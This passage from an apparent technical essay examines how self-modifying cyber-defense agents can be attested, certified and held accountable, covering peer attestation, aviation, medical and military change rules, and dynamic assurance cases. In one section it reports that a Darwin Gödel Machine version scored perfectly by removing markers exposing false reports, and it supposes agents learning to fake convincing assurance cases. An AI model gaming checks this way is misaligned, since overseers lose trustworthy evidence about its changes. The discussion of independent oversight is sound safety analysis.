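Several protocols attest a whole group of devices by passing a request from one to the next and combining the answers. Carpent and colleagues point out that protocols such as SEDA, SANA and LISA need the connections between devices to stay almost unchanged until every device has finished computing. Vehicles that are within radio range of each other for five seconds couldn't complete a seven-second measurement, but they could exchange stored ones. A vehicle could also carry its neighbors' measurements to others, and although it could lose or delay them, it couldn't forge them without the neighbors' keys. Carpent and colleagues built their system on single devices and only proposed the group version.

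Peers also need keys that let them check each other's evidence. The AICA report's appendix on security and trust mentions giving each agent a random selection from a large pool of keys, so that any two agents are likely to share one. If each agent gets 100 keys from a pool of 10,000, two agents have about a 64 percent chance of sharing at least one. Pairs without a shared key can't check each other directly. Several agents may also hold the same key, so a valid authentication code doesn't prove which of them sent the message. Separate signing keys solve this problem but require more computation.

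The appendix also proposes judging agents by their behavior, through reputation scores or by observing nearby agents when the control node is out of reach. This needs no list of hashes and may expose a poisoned agent whose code looks legitimate. But an agent that has just improved its detector also behaves differently, and malware can behave well until it has a good score.

### A less destructive response

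DACER, the system described in Dafoe, Chen and Chen's *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026), handles a suspicious peer more cautiously than Blue-17 does. Each computer in a car checks randomly chosen parts of its own stored software from a protected area of its processor. If a check fails, the computer's storage controller restores the previous version. Its peers periodically request a secret value that the protected area releases only if all checks since the last restart have succeeded. If the value is missing or wrong, they report this to the car's main controller, which waits for a safe moment to restart the computer. It wouldn't restart the brake controller while the car was moving, for example.

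On prototype hardware, the steps by which peers check one another took between 7.7 and 14.5 milliseconds each, and restoring the old software took 1.3 seconds. A false alarm can occur when an infected verifier tampers with a healthy computer's answer. Dafoe and colleagues show that the chance of this is at most

1 − (D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₖ)

where k is the number of infected verifiers and each D is the probability that the verifier's own checks have detected its infection. With two infected verifiers and a 90 percent detection probability for each, the limit is 19 percent. This would be alarming if peers could destroy each other, but in DACER the result is an unnecessary restart at a safe time.

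DACER would undo even an agent's legitimate self-modification unless the system had registered the new version as good. Registration took 5.7 seconds for 400 kilobytes of software, a delay that matters little for a rare factory update but would recur with every self-modification. DACER also checks only permanent storage for malware, and it works inside one car, where the main controller can reach every computer.

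Its division of labor would still have helped Blue-17. After receiving the bad signature, Blue-17 could have ignored Blue-23's advice, stopped accepting changes from it and sent it a new challenge. Blue-23's own core could have restored an earlier version if its checks had failed. De Lucia and colleagues suggest requiring several nodes to agree before an agent copies itself to another device. A vote would make one forged message less dangerous, but it wouldn't help if all the voters relied on the same list of outdated hashes.

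### Self-modifying code that reveals tampering

Attestation needs a verifier that the device can reach. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026) proposes a check that a program can run on itself. A routine reads the program's code eight bytes at a time and combines each piece with a running total. Properties of the total then determine how the routine rewrites its own arithmetic, for instance by turning an addition into a subtraction. The final result depends on the code and the sequence of rewrites. The program also measures how long the routine takes.

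The timing is meant to expose an attacker who runs altered code while showing the routine a clean copy. Each time the routine rewrites itself, the attacker has to make the same change in both copies, which takes time. In tests on a laptop, the best version checked 32.5 kilobytes of code in about 0.18 milliseconds on average. A program that reproduced the same calculation without modifying itself needed about 16.3 milliseconds, or 90 times as long. However, a simpler self-modifying version ran about eight times slower than its ordinary equivalent, because it kept changing instructions that the processor had already begun to handle and had to start again.

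Morse and Kozsik verified with a proof checker that, under eight assumptions, tampering triggers an alarm, though possibly only after the altered code has run. One assumption is that the clock hasn't been falsified. Malware that controls the operating system's kernel can falsify it, so they claim no protection against such malware without an external clock. Another assumption is that an alteration changes the result, but an attacker who alters two eight-byte pieces can make the changes cancel out. Morse and Kozsik don't claim the method is equivalent to cryptographic attestation.

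The routine rewrites itself to detect changes, while a defense agent rewrites itself to adapt. A legitimate patch to the protected code would set off the same alarm as an attack unless something updated the expected results, and malware that could update them could hide its own changes. The method also needs memory that is writable and executable at the same time, which many hosts forbid. It could add some protection for parts of the agent that never change, on a host without special security hardware, but it can't prove to a distant peer that the agent is sound.

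### Staying hidden and proving one's state

AICA has to stay hidden from malware, but it also has to report data on request so that its controller can judge whether it is trustworthy. These duties conflict because any reply reveals some information. A radio reply can reveal a vehicle's position, and malware on the host may detect the processor time a measurement takes. An enemy can use a list of installed software to choose which known flaws to try, and a detailed history of changes to find out which attacks the agent has learned to detect.

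*ERASMUS* increases the risk of exposing a hidden agent. It drops the check on who is requesting measurements, because sending stored results uses almost none of the device's resources, and it doesn't encrypt the results. These choices are reasonable for an ordinary sensor, but a defense agent would need both protections. Without them, anyone could confirm its presence and see when its software changed.

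The agent can also reveal less in each answer. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that limits each authorized verifier to information about its own software container and that container's dependencies. Property-based attestation can reveal even less, because a peer may need only a signed yes or no. The control node could collect the full history later over a safer link.

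Hiding the message itself can also leave it incomplete, even when the agent sending it is healthy. In the Blue-17 scenario, the agent splits its message to the control node into many small pieces, mixes them with normal traffic and sends them by different routes. If a message has ten pieces and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving, the whole message arrives only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Sending extra pieces would help, but would create more traffic for the enemy to notice.

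An agent that keeps silent to avoid detection looks the same from outside as one that malware has disabled. Engineers could reduce this ambiguity by setting reporting times before the mission, so that silence at other times is expected. An enemy could learn a fixed timetable and listen at those times, so the agents could derive irregular times from a shared secret. A missing report would still not prove that the agent was compromised, because jamming could have blocked it.

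## Approving a system that changes after approval

While peers decide whether to trust a changed agent for the rest of a mission, a certifier has to decide beforehand whether the agent may enter service, and normally does so by examining one version. Suppose a certifier approves version 5 of the vehicle's agent on Monday, and the agent lowers its scan threshold on Tuesday. The certificate is then based on tests and inspections of a version that no longer runs on the vehicle. Most of that evidence probably still holds, but somebody has to work out which parts do.

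Kott and colleagues listed a more basic question among their research challenges: "is V&V applicable to agents' knowledge?" Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Code usually has a specification, but a stored episode, such as "restarting the navigation computer cleared the alarm", has none, and even an accurate one can lead to a bad decision. They also asked how to measure what agents and swarms achieve before declaring them fit for service. Théron and Kott expected certification to be complex, partly because the agents have to fit the engineering processes that armed forces already use.

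Those processes, and their civilian counterparts, already regulate what happens when an approved system changes.

### Weapons and military software

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires developers to verify and test any change to a weapon after it has passed its initial operational tests, to confirm that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. They rerun earlier tests on the new version, look for new operating states, and test those as necessary. The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already had this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a change caused by machine learning also calls for new testing.

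The directive treats the conditions of a blackout as foreseeable. Its definition of "failure" lists communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). The current text also requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources, a requirement that Scharre (2023) marks as new in an annotated copy. A signed history of changes would help with the auditing, but it wouldn't explain why a language model wrote a particular patch.

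The directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover a purely defensive cyber agent. The exclusion probably matters less if the agent runs on an armed drone. If the agent replaces a program on the drone's targeting computer, it has changed the weapon, and the retesting rule applies regardless of who or what made the change.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. The rewrite may alter the retesting rule, which comes from the January 2023 text.

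A newer Pentagon instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software," comes closer to the agent's situation. It took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. An agent could keep such a record during a blackout, but it couldn't get human approval, and nearly everything in a cyber-defense agent is security-critical. The instruction governs software development, so it is unclear whether it covers a program that rewrites itself in the field.

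A September 2026 Pentagon memorandum on defenses against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, is also meant to speed up approval. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and approvers can issue conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Another goal is to cut the time it takes to get permission to operate and connect a tested system to days or weeks. Even that may be too slow for an agent under attack, which may need its change within minutes. During a blackout, only the agent or its fixed core could judge whether a change is material.

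### Aircraft software

Civil aviation rules let developers change part of a program without having the whole program approved again. DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for aircraft software, requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. After a change, the developer analyzes which parts of the program it could affect and verifies those parts again. Two exceptions are relevant to a self-modifying agent.

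The first is user-modifiable software. The developer sets a boundary around the part of a program that an airline may change, within stated limits, without going back to the regulator. The developer must first show that nothing inside the boundary can interfere with the software outside it. The fixed core needs the same kind of boundary around the agent.

The other exception covers files of values, such as tables of limits, that a program reads. A developer may verify a new file separately from the program, but only after showing that the program correctly handles every file with the permitted structure and copes with malformed ones. CrowdStrike's Falcon would have failed this test, because it crashed on a rule that fitted Falcon's own 21-field definition.

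If the agent keeps its knowledge in a fixed structure, engineers can verify in advance that no permitted content will crash the program or make it exceed its authority, but not that the content will be sensible.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more cautious. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in service. An aircraft maker could still use that guidance for an agent that chooses among frozen models, as ADSP's selector does.

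### Deciding in advance what may change

Medical regulators faced the same problem with software that improves as it collects data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

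The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications states which changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also specifies whether the software or a person will carry them out, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and distribute it. It includes the criteria that a change has to meet.
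- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

A change that fails its test stays out of the device, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new review. The FDA advises manufacturers to propose only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gave the example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. An approved plan could allow retraining the software to raise fewer false alarms without missing more real ones, but not adding a claim that it could predict the instability 15 minutes ahead. A plan for a defense agent has to restrict even changes that seem to be routine improvements because, unlike in a hospital, someone may be planting false alarms. On an infected vehicle, for example, the rule that exempted tire reports from inspection appeared to reduce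 false alarms.

The European Union's AI Act similarly allows some planned changes without a new assessment. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment don't count as substantial.

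The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to an agent built only for warships. The high-risk rules might not apply to a civilian version either. The Act classifies some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. That exclusion is a better fit for a program that only detects malware than for one that can also shut down a pump. Cars and civil aircraft mostly remain under their own sectors' laws.

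The EU's rules for high-risk AI are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### A plan for detection rules

Suppose a developer wants permission to let the vehicle's agent edit its detection rules but not its response code. A predetermined plan might look like this, with illustrative figures.

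| Part of the plan | What the developer fixes before the mission |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A scan threshold between 5 and 200 probes an hour, and up to 40 new rules built from an approved template |
| Forbidden changes | Exemptions from inspection, and any edit to the response code, the permissions, the tests or the plan |
| Effect of a new rule | It may raise an alert or hold a connection for up to 60 seconds, but it may not delete or quarantine anything or delay brake messages |
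| Test | The new rule holds none of 30,000 preloaded samples of normal traffic, and the agent still detects every preloaded attack it detected before |
| Installation | The updater in the fixed core confirms the result, keeps the old rules and restores them if alerts exceed 20 an hour |
| Record | The core logs the change, the reason for it and the test results for later review |

The limit on what a new rule can do is essential because detection rules determine when the response code runs. A bad rule could cause the response code to block messages from the brakes, even if that code has not changed.

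Under the plan, the agent could lower its scan threshold from 100 to 10. If the maintenance laptop then looked like an intruder, the agent would raise an alert or interrupt the laptop's connection for a minute. The core would reject the exemption for tire reports no matter how well it scored. It would also reject a repair to the log reader, even a good one, so the flaw would remain until the link returned.

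The test uses preloaded traffic so that malware can't influence what counts as passing. The agent may use local recordings to decide that it needs a rule, but not as evidence that the rule is harmless. A clean run still covers only traffic like the samples, and malware can send other kinds. Malware could also exploit the cap on alerts by deliberately triggering 20 to make the core discard a good rule.

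A certifier can examine some of these permissions exhaustively. There are 196 whole-number thresholds from 5 to 200, and engineers could test them all. If the rule template offers 50 message types, 20 time windows and 10 counts, it allows 10,000 possible rules, which a computer could also test one by one. But those rules can be combined into nearly 50 million pairs, and there are far too many possible sets of 40 rules to test.

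The certifier therefore has to rely on limits that hold for any combination of rules, and a limit on each rule may not be enough. If 40 rules each held the same connection for a minute in turn, they would cut it off for 40 minutes. The core has to limit the total time the agent can hold any connection.

To approve a predetermined plan, a certifier must thus judge whether every version the plan allows is safe enough, rather than whether a single version is safe. This is harder, so an approvable plan will usually be narrow. Such plans suit changes to thresholds and simple rules. A plan that let the agent "improve the code in any way that passes the tests" would leave the certifier with the same problem as before, because the tests would be the only limit.

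### An argument with replaceable evidence

A plan specifies which changes the agent may make, but a certifier may also want current evidence that the changed system meets its requirements. An assurance case organizes this evidence by dividing a claim, such as "the agent will not delay brake messages", into smaller claims and supporting each with tests, proofs or analyses. Engineers normally finish the case before the system enters service.

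Radu Calinescu, Danny Weyns and colleagues proposed an assurance case that changes with the system in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018). Their method, ENTRUST, applies to a system with a controller that monitors it and switches it between configurations. Before deployment, engineers write the structure of the argument and fill in the parts that won't change. These include evidence that the controller follows its specification, which engineers get by checking a formal model of the controller. They also test the software that runs this model directly, which doesn't change either.

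The argument has gaps for evidence that depends on the configuration in use. When conditions change, the controller updates a probabilistic model of the system with the latest measurements and calculates whether each available configuration would meet the requirements. It selects one that would, and ENTRUST fills the gaps in the argument with the results. A person reading the case later can see why the system chose that configuration and what evidence supported the choice.

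In one of the two case studies, the researchers simulated an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors. The controller could switch sensors on or off and change the vehicle's speed. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 meters traveled, use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance, and keep its running cost low. If the controller couldn't find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in the sensors, the vehicle had to stop.

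A simplified calculation shows what the controller has to redo. If a sensor takes r measurements a second, a fraction p of them are accurate, and the vehicle moves at v meters per second, the number of accurate measurements in 10 meters is

N = r × p × 10/v

With r = 5, p = 0.8 and v = 2, N is exactly 20. If the sensor slows to four measurements a second, N falls to 16 and the old evidence no longer supports the claim. Slowing the vehicle to 1.6 meters per second brings N back to 20. At 3 joules per measurement, the vehicle uses 75 joules, which is within the limit. The new figures go into the argument, but the evidence that the vehicle stops when no configuration works does not change.

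The other case study was a currency-trading system that chose among outside services for tasks such as market analysis. At least 90 percent of its runs had to succeed, within limits on response time and cost. If the controller couldn't find a suitable combination of services in time, the system skipped the step that placed orders, so it wouldn't trade on stale data. In both studies, the researchers altered the performance of the sensors or services. The controllers adapted, and ENTRUST produced an updated argument for the new configuration.

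The studies show that the same approach can work in two quite different systems, but both chose among configurations engineers had defined. The controller never rewrote itself, and nobody was attacking it. Checking every configuration also becomes slow when there are many.

ENTRUST works well for the defense agent when a threshold changes, because the core could recalculate the expected false alarms and detections and update the case. It works less well for a new rule, because the core would need a model of what the rule does. If the agent rewrote its response-planning code, the change could invalidate the argument's structure as well as its evidence, and engineers would have to write a new argument.

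### When the agent testifies for itself

In a dynamic assurance case, the system under examination supplies evidence in its own favor. An agent that wrote both a patch and its tests could repeat the same misunderstanding in both. An agent that selected changes by how convincing their assurance cases looked could learn to produce convincing cases even when the changes are bad. Similarly, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed false reports.

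However, regulators already rely on evidence from the organizations they regulate. Aircraft makers, for example, run most of their own software tests. DO-178C reduces the conflict of interest by requiring someone other than the author to do many of the checks on the most critical software. On a disconnected vehicle, the fixed core can do the independent checking by running tests that the agent can't edit. Similarly, in ENTRUST, a controller that doesn't change evaluates configurations of the system it controls.

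This reply is sound only to the extent that the core can obtain its own data. Suppose malware makes the underwater vehicle's sensor appear 80 percent accurate when it is only 40 percent accurate. The controller will calculate 20 accurate measurements in 10 meters when the true number is 10. The assurance case will then be wrong, even though it is complete and up to date and the controller worked correctly.

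The argument should therefore state where each piece of evidence came from. A claim that rests only on data the malware could have altered should count as unsupported, and the core should withdraw any permission that depends on it. For example, if the core loses its independent measurement of brake-message delays, it could stop new rules from holding connections and let them only raise alerts. That would leave the host less protected when an attack may be under way, but otherwise the attacker could supply the evidence used to justify the agent's permissions.

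### Who answers for a change nobody reviewed

Suppose that 20 hours into a blackout the agent installs a rule that delays steering messages, and the vehicle hits someone. No person chose that rule or saw it beforehand. Existing policies still hold people responsible, though not always the same people.

MeriTalk reports that under the Pentagon's software instruction, developers and their teams remain fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI. This requirement is clear when a developer can read the code before releasing it. It is harder to apply to code that the agent wrote weeks after the team finished its work, unless the developer is responsible for everything the agent was able to write.

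The Department of Defense requires people who authorize, direct or operate autonomous weapons to act with appropriate care and under the law of war. NATO's principles for the use of AI are more general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes them as requiring that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The NATO wording rules out holding the agent responsible, but it doesn't settle whether the commander, the developer or the certifier should be held responsible for the steering rule.

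In *Mind the Gap*, its 2015 report on fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argued that such assignments of responsibility may fail in practice. Commanders and programmers could escape liability, it said, because they often couldn't have foreseen or prevented what the weapon did. Self-modification strengthens this argument, since even the people who built the agent may not know what code it was running. The argument is weakened, however, because people can foresee the general risk of letting an agent rewrite itself, even if they can't foresee the particular change.

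European civil law takes the second view. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes a product's ability to keep learning a factor in deciding whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm caused by that behavior. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive helps the person the vehicle hit, but it doesn't determine whether a commander acted reasonably in sending the vehicle out.

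A predetermined plan would make it easier to divide responsibility for an accident. If the plan allowed the steering rule, the developer who proposed that limit and the certifier who accepted it have to explain their decisions. If the plan forbade the rule and the core installed it anyway, the fault lies with whoever built or verified the core. A commander who sent the vehicle on a six-month voyage under a plan approved for two weeks would be responsible for that decision. Investigators need the plan, the core's log and the version of the agent that was running at the time of the accident to tell these cases apart, so the vehicle has to preserve all three even if it later rolls the agent back.
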